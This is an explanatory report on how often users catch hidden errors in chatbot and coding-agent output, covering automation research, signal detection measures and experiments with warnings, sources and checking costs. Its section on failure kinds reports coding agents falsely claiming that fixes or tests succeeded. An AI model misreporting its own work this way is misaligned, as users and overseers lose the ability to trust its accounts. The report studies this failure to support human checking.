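# How often users detect hidden failures in AI outputs

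## What a hidden failure is and how its detection is measured

Chatbots and coding agents (programs that edit files and run commands on a user's behalf) run on large language models, which learn to write from very large amounts of text. Their output is fluent whether or not it is correct, so a user who receives a wrong answer may miss the error and file the brief, merge the code or follow the advice. How often users notice such errors matters to them, to everyone who relies on their work, and to the companies that build these systems. A company that waits for complaints learns only about the failures that users notice.

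A failure is hidden when nothing in the output or its surroundings reveals it, so a user finds it only by checking or from prior knowledge. A failure is visible when, for example, the program crashes, a test fails, or the answer is obviously absurd. Much of the literature instead uses the term "hallucination", meaning plausible output that is false or has no basis in its source. Hidden failures and hallucinations only partly overlap, because faulty code is not usually called a hallucination, and an obviously absurd hallucination is a visible failure.

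### Four kinds of failure

Hidden failures come in at least four kinds, each with its own research literature.

- A fabricated reference is a citation to a paper, case or book that does not exist. In *Zhang v Chen* (2024), a Canadian court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and to audit all of the lawyer's files after ChatGPT's invented citations turned up in a child custody dispute. The case is among those that Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite in their review of how people deal with wrong AI answers.
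- A silent defect is a fault in code that passes the checks the user sees. For an experiment on programmers and a coding agent, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, prepared a billing function that should have subtracted refunds from a member's running total. It ignored them, and the checks supplied with the task still passed. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance that should have been zero and was not.
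- A false completion claim is an agent's statement that it did a task, test or check when it did not, or when the attempt did not succeed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a user with a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after the user objected did the agent look again and find that its routine threw away every database command it was supposed to run.
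- Plausible but wrong advice is the broadest kind. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), another case in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website. The correct information stood elsewhere on the same site.

In the database case, the agent had changed the code, and only the claim about the result was false. A claim can also lack support in a subtler way. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, includes a report in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol said its final program worked on two development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

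Whether a failure is hidden depends on the available checks, the user's knowledge and when the output is examined, as well as on the error itself. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants some incorrect code that passed the supplied checks and some that failed them, with a comment beside the failed check pointing to the problem. With a thorough set of tests, much of the code that passed would have failed. A family lawyer may know at once that a cited custody case does not exist, while other users may not. The database fix was a hidden failure when the agent reported it, but became visible as soon as the server restarted.

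Wrong answers can be very hard to tell from right ones by how they are written. For a quiz experiment in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had chatbots write both correct answers and false but plausible ones. One false answer credits Hearst Castle, which Julia Morgan designed, to an Italian immigrant named Giancarlo Fabbroni, and adds that he was commissioned in 1915 and died in poverty. Among the answers written in a neutral tone, the correct ones averaged 66 words and the false ones 65.

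People often say they spot errors by noticing something odd. When *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) asked students how they recognise a hallucination, slightly less than half of the comments mentioned answers that looked inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. That method works on visible failures but works worst on omissions, because they leave nothing odd on the page to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested how well people and models find flaws in written reasoning, found that both had more trouble detecting a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabrication.

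### From doubt to changed behaviour

To act differently because of an error, a user has to doubt the output, check it, find the error and then change course. Blanchard and colleagues group these steps into skepticism (recognising that a response may be wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (whether the response affects the decision). They split verification in two because a person can check and still not find the error.

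People do not always go through these steps in order. Someone may doubt an answer but use it anyway because a deadline is near. Someone else may reject an answer out of caution, without having found anything wrong with it, and this looks like successful detection if the answer happens to be false.

In the review, doubt has two sources. One is the output, when it seems implausible or conflicts with what the reader knows. The other is the type of content, because a reader who has learned that citations and figures are often wrong may check them even when they look right. A hidden failure rarely raises the first kind of doubt unless the user happens to know the subject, so doubt has to come mostly from the second source. Yet Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content to see whether people check the riskier types more.

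The review's main finding is that studies measure reliance on AI far more often than skepticism or verification. It tabulates 18 studies and marks which of these steps each one examined. All 18 are marked for reliance, six for verification and two for skepticism, and none for all three. The marks are the reviewers' own judgement, and the collection is mixed (one study concerns political debates with GPT-4 and involves no AI error), but the imbalance is too large to result from how the studies were sorted. This imbalance limits what the studies can explain. One trial in the table found that the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Perhaps the students never doubted the advice, or doubted it but did not check, or checked but missed the error. Each would call for a different remedy, but a measure of reliance cannot distinguish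 them.

Dissanayake and colleagues did record most of the steps. Their 36 participants produced 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect:

| Stage | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something that the task's requirements put at risk | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
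| Ended with the defect fixed | 28 |

Most of the loss came between checking at all and checking something relevant. In 23 attempts, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five more, they had proof of the failure on the screen but misread it. Two of the 28 repairs were made without a targeted test. Measuring only whether people checked would have given a rate of 92%, while measuring only the finished code would have given 39%. The table omits the first step, doubt, because the logs recorded actions, and a programmer who reads the code closely and says nothing leaves little trace in them.

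### Detection rate, false alarm rate and sensitivity

The detection rate is the share of erroneous outputs that users recognise as erroneous. It can mislead on its own, because a user who rejects every output has a detection rate of 100% but gets no benefit from the system. Studies therefore also need to report the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that users wrongly judge to be erroneous. An experiment can measure this only if some of the outputs are correct.

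To combine the two, researchers borrow signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI outputs. In the model, every output seems wrong to the reader to some degree. Erroneous outputs seem more wrong on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. The reader sets a threshold and objects to any output that seems more wrong than that.

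Two quantities describe such a reader. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. With "hit rate" for the detection rate, the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

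The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to call an output wrong.

Suppose a company adds a warning to its chatbot, and researchers test users on 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
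|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 35% |
| d′ | 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09 | 0.67 − (−0.39) = 1.06 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Correct answers doubted, of 80 | 16 | 28 |

The detection rate has risen by a quarter, but d′ has stayed near 1.1. The users have become more suspicious of everything without getting better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, and their share of correct judgements has fallen from 76% to 67%. If hits had risen to 75% while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%, d′ would have gone up to about 1.5, and the users would have become better at telling the two apart.

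The warning can still be useful. If looking up a doubted answer takes a minute and a missed error leads to a court sanction, three more catches are worth twelve needless look-ups. But the warning only makes users more cautious, and a designer who wants to improve their judgement would have to try something else.

One experiment in the review by Blanchard and colleagues resembles the invented case. It gave 400 people advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that only implied the answer. Each intervention reduced the use of wrong advice in at least some settings, but the interventions generally did not improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Similar accuracy can also hide differences in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who worked with different AI designs had similar overall accuracy, but those who received direct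 recommendations required less evidence before they decided.

Many studies reverse the labels used here. Pak and colleagues call it a hit when a person follows a correct answer and a false alarm when a person follows a wrong one, so their false alarm is a missed error in this report's terms. Reversing the labels flips the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reverses them, and it counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. This excludes every case in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, which are the errors a person is least likely to catch.

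The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. It also gives no finite d′ when nobody in a study catches a given error, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. In such cases, researchers use corrections or measures with fewer assumptions, as Pak and colleagues did when their data failed a test for the bell shape.

### The missing denominator

A detection rate is the number of errors users detected divided by the number there were to find. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the second number. When users complain about 50 invented references, the detection rate is 83% if the system produced 60 of them and 1% if it produced 5,000, so the rate can't be worked out from complaints alone.

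Surveys cannot measure how often users miss hidden failures, because people can report only the failures they noticed. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of respondents said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One respondent had noticed none but could not "rule out being affected", and the same uncertainty applies to everyone, including the 18%.

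Researchers can get the denominator of a detection rate in two ways. They can plant a known number of errors, or they can have somebody other than the user audit a sample of outputs and count the errors. Yang and colleagues first gathered 395 claims by coding agents that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. From these they could learn what such claims look like and how much trouble they cause, but not how many went unchallenged. So they also drew 435 work reports at random and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 of them, or 37%, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. This figure is more likely too low than too high, since the auditors left a claim unresolved where the records could not settle it. To get a detection rate, one would still have to go back to the 162 reports and count the users who objected.

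The kinds of evidence differ mostly in whether they count the hidden failures, the ones users detected, or both. Experiments with planted errors count both, and they also measure false alarm rates when some outputs are correct, but their results depend on which errors the researchers chose. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Comparisons of agents' reports with their records count the false claims but not the users who noticed them. Logs and surveys record only the errors that people noticed. Audits of published papers find invented references that the author and reviewers missed, but not those the author deleted before submission. Court cases and press reports show that one person missed an error and another caught it, but they don't count the errors nobody caught. Telemetry, the data a product records about its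 own use, covers far more people than any experiment, but it doesn't show whether a five-star rating was for a true or a false answer.

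## What research on automation predicts about missed errors

Research on how well people supervise machines is discouraging. Most of it concerns control rooms, lie detection and luggage screening. It gives grounds for predictions about AI users, but only experiments with AI can test them.

### Supervising a machine that usually works

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where a control system does the routine work and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then give that same operator the job of noticing when the automation fails. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to this job. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Operators also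 stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

People can also miss errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for certain decisions, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Someone who asks a chatbot a legal question because they don't know the law is in much the same position. Skills also fade without use, so even an experienced operator may lose them after years of monitoring.

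Bainbridge noticed that automation can hide its own faults. A controller that keeps compensating for a drifting variable makes the plant look normal until the drift is beyond control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", a standard that hidden failures by definition do not meet.

She bases her argument on other people's studies, and the half-hour limit applies to continuous watching, not to reading a chatbot's answer. Her point about long reliable service applies better to chatbot users because it depends on the operator's past experience with the system.

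*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on two effects that researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias leads people using an imperfect decision aid to make errors of omission (missing a problem the aid did not flag) and commission (following the aid when it is wrong). Parasuraman and Manzey explained both effects mainly by where people direct their attention. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. If the same holds for language models, expertise alone will not protect users, and telling them to be careful will help little.

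### Belief as the default

According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people presume that others are honest, and the possibility of a lie does not occur to them unless something triggers suspicion. Clare and Levine tested this by showing people true and false statements in interviews and asking them to list their thoughts. Fewer than 5% of participants who had not yet been asked about honesty mentioned it.

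Asking people to look for lies helps less than one might expect. Across many experiments, as Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection*, people judge correctly just under 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They lean towards belief, so they do better on true statements than on lies. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of messages:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

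A judge who correctly identifies 70% of truths and 38% of lies scores 54% when the two are equally common. If only 5% of the messages are lies, the same judge scores 68% without being any better at catching lies. Someone who believes everything would score 95% and catch no lies. Similarly, a user of a mostly correct chatbot can have nearly all true beliefs and still detect none of its errors.

In Levine's theory, the triggers for doubt include an apparent motive to deceive, a statement that contradicts itself, a conflict with something the listener knows, and a warning from a third party. With a hidden failure, only outside knowledge or a warning is likely to prompt doubt. Levine also found that people detect most everyday lies after the fact, from a confession or from evidence. Similarly, the database user did not learn that a coding agent's fix had failed until they restarted the server.

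The theory is about lies, though, and a chatbot's error may not be a lie. People may also be more or less suspicious of a program's statements than of a person's. Some psychologists dispute that people believe by default, and see belief as a sensible guess when there is little else to go on. In one of their experiments, people without useful cues tended to judge speakers by what they had been told about how many lied. If these psychologists are right, telling users a system's true error rate should change how much they believe it.

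### Rare errors

People miss things more often when they are rare, even when they know what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 adults, who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The last column of the table multiplies the miss rate by the number of tools there would be in 1,000 searches.

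| Searches containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed | Tools missed per 1,000 searches, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 50 |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 19 |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 6 |

The miss rate tripled as tools became rarer, but the number of missed tools fell by almost 90%. Similarly, users of a more reliable AI system could catch a smaller share of its errors but miss fewer in total.

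When people could correct themselves, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that observers had often seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. This explanation is disputed. Fleck and Mitroff discuss a later study by Wolfe's group in which penalties for answering too fast did not lower the miss rate much. An earlier study of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, found no significant effect of rarity.

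Much larger samples suggest that people miss extremely rare targets far more often than less rare ones. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the searches came from a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items and spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

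When targets are rare, people typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This suggests that they demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. In signal detection terms, the criterion c rises, but sensitivity (d′) does not necessarily fall.

How far this applies to AI depends on the work. A lawyer reading a brief has time to go back, like the participants who could correct themselves. A programmer who approves an agent's actions one after another with a keypress is more like the participants who couldn't.

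### How well people inspect work without AI

People also miss errors in work that AI didn't produce. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. Working alone, they found 63%, a rate he considered consistent with earlier studies of spreadsheets and program code. Groups of three found 83%, but only by pooling the errors their members had already found alone.

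Professionals also miss a lot. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at around 20% to 30%. The researcher who wrote it suggests that about half of those misses may happen because cancer is rare, which is hard to reconcile with the study of radiologists that found no effect of rarity.

A 60% detection rate for AI errors would therefore not show that AI had made people careless. To show that, a study would also have to give comparable people the same errors in work they believed a human had done. Panko's students also knew that their job was to find errors. Most people who ask a chatbot a question aren't setting out to find errors, so they will probably detect a smaller share of them.

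### When checking pays

Some failures to check are lapses of attention, but others may be reasonable decisions to save time. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe earlier models in which reliance depends on how likely people think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A simple version needs four quantities:

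- p, the chance that the output is wrong
- q, the chance that a check finds the error if there is one
- L, the loss if the error slips through
- k, the cost of checking

A user who never checks loses p × L on average. A user who checks always pays k, and still suffers the loss when the output is wrong and the check misses the error, which happens with probability p × (1 − q). Checking is cheaper when

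k + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L

and this simplifies to

p × q × L > k

Dividing by q × L gives the threshold: checking pays only when p is greater than k / (q × L).

If a check takes 3 minutes and finds half of all errors, and a missed error takes an hour to repair, then checking saves time on average when the error rate is above 3 / (0.5 × 60), or 10%.

| Chance of an error | Average cost without checking | Average cost with checking |
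|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 10% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |

This assumes that a detected error takes no effort to fix and that checking never leads the user to reject a correct answer. The threshold is higher if either assumption is false.

How many errors a check finds matters as much as the effort it takes. If a quick reread finds only one error in ten, the threshold at which checking is worthwhile rises to 50%. The generic checks in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had this weakness.

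The threshold also rises when someone else bears part of the loss. If the user loses only a quarter of the hour and a client, judge or colleague loses the rest, checking saves the user time only when the error rate is above 40%. If the user bears a tenth of the loss, the threshold reaches 100%, so checking never saves the user time. Checking still saves time overall when the error rate is above 10%. At an error rate of 30%, a user who bears a quarter of the loss saves time by not checking, but the other person loses more than the user saves.

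### The case for not checking

If a system is wrong 2% of the time and the other figures stay the same, checking 100 answers takes 300 minutes and saves about 60. Skipping the checks is then the better choice, even though the user will miss errors. Levine makes a similar argument about people, that presuming they are honest is usually correct and allows communication to work. Too much checking also does harm. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

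So a missed error is not in itself evidence of poor judgement. But the objection is weaker when it treats reliability as a property of the whole system. A chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time overall may be wrong much more often about citations, and p in the rule is the chance that this particular answer is wrong. The consequences of errors vary even more. If an invented case in a court filing takes up 40 hours of the lawyer's time, a 3-minute check that finds half of such errors saves time on average whenever the chance of an invented case exceeds 0.25%.

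Users also don't know p and have to estimate it, partly from the errors they have noticed, so hidden failures bias their estimate downwards. Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time and a user notices a quarter of its errors. The user sees an error rate of 5%, which is below the 10% threshold in the example, and reasonably stops checking. After that, the user notices even fewer errors, and the system seems to have improved.

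### Predictions

Taken together, the theories and the rule predict lower detection rates under three conditions that experiments with AI can vary:

- The system is more reliable. Long periods without trouble reduce monitoring, rare errors are harder to catch, and fewer answers are worth checking.
- Checking costs more time, effort or knowledge, or other work competes for the user's attention.
- Nothing signals a fault, so the user has no reason to begin doubting.

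The explanations differ on what would help. If people skip checks because of the effort, they should check more when checking becomes easier or when they have more to lose. Instructions and training will not be enough if Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention. The effect of warnings is harder to predict. Levine's theory includes them among the triggers for suspicion, yet in his first experiment people who had reason to be suspicious still leaned towards belief. The best test would be cases where a check takes seconds and an error would seriously harm the user. If users still miss errors then, the effort of checking is probably not the reason.

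## Experiments with false facts and invented sources

In the simplest experiments on AI errors, researchers show people answers to factual questions, some of them wrong, and record how they respond. Sometimes participants rate the accuracy of each answer. Sometimes they answer the question themselves while seeing the AI's answer, and researchers count how often they adopt a wrong one. A few researchers put the errors into material for a different task, such as writing a summary, and look for them in the finished work. This design is closer to ordinary use than rating, which is the easiest test because asking people to rate accuracy suggests to them that something may be wrong.

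The experiments differ from ordinary use in ways that push detection rates in opposite directions. Most participants were paid volunteers who spent 15 to 20 minutes on questions someone else had picked. They had no use for the answers, so they had less reason to check them than a lawyer with a filing due. But in four of the six experiments below, half to two thirds of the answers were wrong. If people overlook rare errors in text as they overlook rare targets in images, they will catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use, where errors are less common. Most of the answers came from models released before the middle of 2025, which companies have since replaced with stronger ones.

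### Rating answers for accuracy

The size of an error greatly affects whether people believe it. For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a public set of test questions for language models. One answer was correct, the "minor hallucination" added a false detail to an otherwise sober text, and the "major hallucination" added conspicuous inventions. When asked what colour the sun is as seen from space, the model wrote that it is white in the correct answer and pale violet in the minor hallucination. In the major hallucination, it wrote that space agencies closely guarded the colour as a secret and that recent revelations pointed to neon green.

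The 419 participants, all U.S. adults, each rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw a notice with every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| Kind of answer | Average rating, no notice | Average rating, with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
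| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

Participants put the three kinds in the right order, but on average they leaned towards believing the minor hallucinations, which scored above the midpoint of 3. Without a notice, even the major ones scored less than half a point below the midpoint. These averages can't be converted into a detection rate, because an average of 3.29 could mean that everyone half believed an answer or that some people believed it fully and others not at all.

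People also overrate a model's answers when researchers have not planted the errors. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues with 301 participants. Each participant saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, from high school to professional level, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They consistently thought the model was more accurate than it was, and its standard explanations did not help them judge. Many of the questions must have been too hard for them, so, like Bainbridge's operator, they were checking work they could not do themselves.

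### How far warnings work

In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the notice lowered people's ratings of wrong answers but did not change their ratings of correct ones. The gap between correct answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and the gap between correct answers and major hallucinations grew from 1.42 to 1.70.

But the improvement was small. The researchers measured effects by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside. The value was 0.59 for the kind of answer, but only 0.01 for how much the notice widened the gap in ratings between the kinds. Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer before rating it, and those who saw the notice used the dislike button more but were about as likely to share. The setting also favoured the notice, because two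 thirds of the answers were wrong and the session took about 16 minutes. People who have seen the same notice under every chatbot answer for a year may no longer read it. The trial of ChatGPT's standard notice with medical students also suggests that a slightly lower rating may not lead to a different decision.

A general notice is also identical on every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. In a second experiment, Steyvers's group began the model's answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", matched to the model's internal confidence. According to UC Irvine, participants' own confidence followed the wording closely, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But when the model is confident and wrong, which is when users most need a warning, the wording will make them more confident too.

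### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually add supporting detail to their answers, and many now add links. Some researchers have argued that explanations should expose errors, since a false answer needs false or irrelevant support, which the reader might notice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States.

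Participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious AI system, and could adopt its answer or choose the other one. Theta was wrong half the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this or give them feedback. The researchers had generated the responses beforehand by asking GPT-4o in ChatGPT why the correct or the incorrect answer was right. The sources were three links that Perplexity AI, a search engine that writes answers, had supplied for the same prompt.

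| What came with Theta's answer | Participants who rejected it when it was wrong | Participants who rejected it when it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

When Theta gave a bare answer, people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones, because the false answer was often the more believable one. The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Some participants would therefore have chosen the wrong answer without Theta, so not all of the 78% who accepted it can be counted as misled.

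Explanations made people less willing to reject any answer. They raised c, the signal detection measure of reluctance to call an answer wrong, from about 0.6 to 0.9, while d′, which measures how well people distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, stayed slightly below zero. Sources alone made people better at choosing which answers to reject, raising d′ from about −0.3 to about +0.15 and leaving c near 0.6, but a d′ of 0.15 is still close to guessing. These values are rough because they were calculated from pooled percentages.

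Explanations probably don't help users spot wrong answers because they come from the same model as the answer and add no independent evidence. ChatGPT wrote equally fluent support for whichever answer the researchers named. Participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.5 out of 7 with an explanation and 2.8 without one. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it included one. Length may have a similar effect, since Steyvers's participants trusted longer explanations more even when the extra text didn't improve accuracy.

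Sources give readers text from outside the model, where they can find something that conflicts with the answer. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with the links. Participants also spent longer on wrong answers with sources than on those without (1.39 minutes against 0.89, when there was no explanation). Adding an explanation undid most of the gain from sources. Participants may have opened slightly fewer links when they already had a satisfying explanation, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

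### When the answer contradicts itself

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers exposed the error by contradicting the answer. In one, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but its explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. In the Brazil question, it answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

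Participants rejected 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. Levine's theory predicts a difference in this direction. But even with contradictions that were visible in the text and took seconds to find, people still gave the wrong answer 70% of the time. They rejected about 27% of wrong answers with no explanation, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation. The comparison rests on only three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not deliberately vary the contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

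The effort of checking can't explain much of this result, but the lack of incentive might, since everyone received the same $3.75 whatever they answered.

### Sources that nobody opens

Kim and colleagues recorded clicks and found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one on all four occasions when Theta supplied them. Overall, people opened a source about 26% of the time. In an earlier study by the same team, the rate was 64% among 16 people who thought aloud for the researchers while using ChatGPT. The different tasks may explain part of the gap, but people also tend to check more when someone is watching.

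When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and about 20% for those who had no sources. Some of this difference may be because people who open sources are also more careful in other ways. Most answers from people who opened a source were still wrong, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

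Sources can also make an answer more credible to people who never read them. Participants were more confident in their answers when Theta supplied links, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for a bare answer). Some wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. Sources also helped the minority who opened them to find errors. For wrong answers, this effect was stronger than the added credibility, but every link in this experiment was genuine.

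An invented source would not have the first effect but might have the second. Kim and colleagues suspect that fake or broken links could make an unreliable answer look more trustworthy, because other researchers have found that flawed and even meaningless explanations raise people's trust. Unless an invented link looks wrong at a glance, people have to open it to discover that it leads nowhere. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened a source only 26% of the time, so they could hardly have detected more than about a quarter of invented links by checking.

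### Making the check easier

If people don't open links because it takes effort, putting the evidence next to the answer should help. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared three arrangements with 560 adults in the United States. Each participant rated nine answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Again, a third were correct, a third had minor errors and a third had major ones. One group saw only the questions and answers. A second also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third had to run a search, with the query already typed in, and upload a screenshot of what they found.

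People who were shown search results and people who searched for themselves both rated wrong answers as less accurate than the first group did, whether the errors were minor or major. Showing people the results worked about as well as having them search. Only those who searched for themselves also rated correct answers as more accurate, and they were more confident in their judgements.

This supports the prediction that people catch more errors when checking is easier. It doesn't show that they would search if given the choice, because the third group had none. Both groups with search results thought less of the model afterwards, presumably because they saw more of its mistakes. That might make a company hesitate to put evidence beside its answers.

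### Who decides to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let participants choose whether to check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, with its answer to each question already on the screen. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

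Checking was mostly a habit. Eighty-two people visited at least one page outside AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, as one would expect of hidden failures.

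Money doesn't explain well why participants checked answers. They earned a bonus of £0.10 per question for accuracy, while a minute of their time was worth about £0.21 at the study's pay rate. By the rule p × q × L > k, a check lasting more than about half a minute was not worth making, even if the answer was certain to be wrong and the check certain to expose it. Yet the largest group did some checking every time.

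People who felt familiar with a topic were also more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its answers more often, including the correct ones. People who knew more about AI and chatbots did not check more, but they answered correctly more often when the chatbot was wrong, so this knowledge may help people judge what they find when they check.

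The chatbot's tone had a less certain effect. Half the participants got a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others, but were not significantly less accurate.

Checking more websites, not counting AI tools, was not associated with better answers. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but consulting more of them than usual on a given question did not help, so the difference may come from the kind of person who does this. The chatbot always provided working links, but people who checked its answers nearly always looked for their own evidence, and the links made up only 1% of the pages participants visited outside AI tools.

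The questions partly explain why websites helped so little. Yazan and colleagues had planned to reuse questions that earlier models had answered badly, but current models got most of them right. So they wrote five of the six themselves, on subjects where websites disagree. One asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. They counted 2009, for France, as correct, but many sources give 2000, for Estonia, which created a legal basis for access that year without calling it a human right. If better models mostly fail where sources conflict, their remaining errors will also be the hardest to settle with a quick search.

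These participants may also have been more inclined to check than most people. Most of those who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the tracking extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording the pages they opened.

### Errors inside other work

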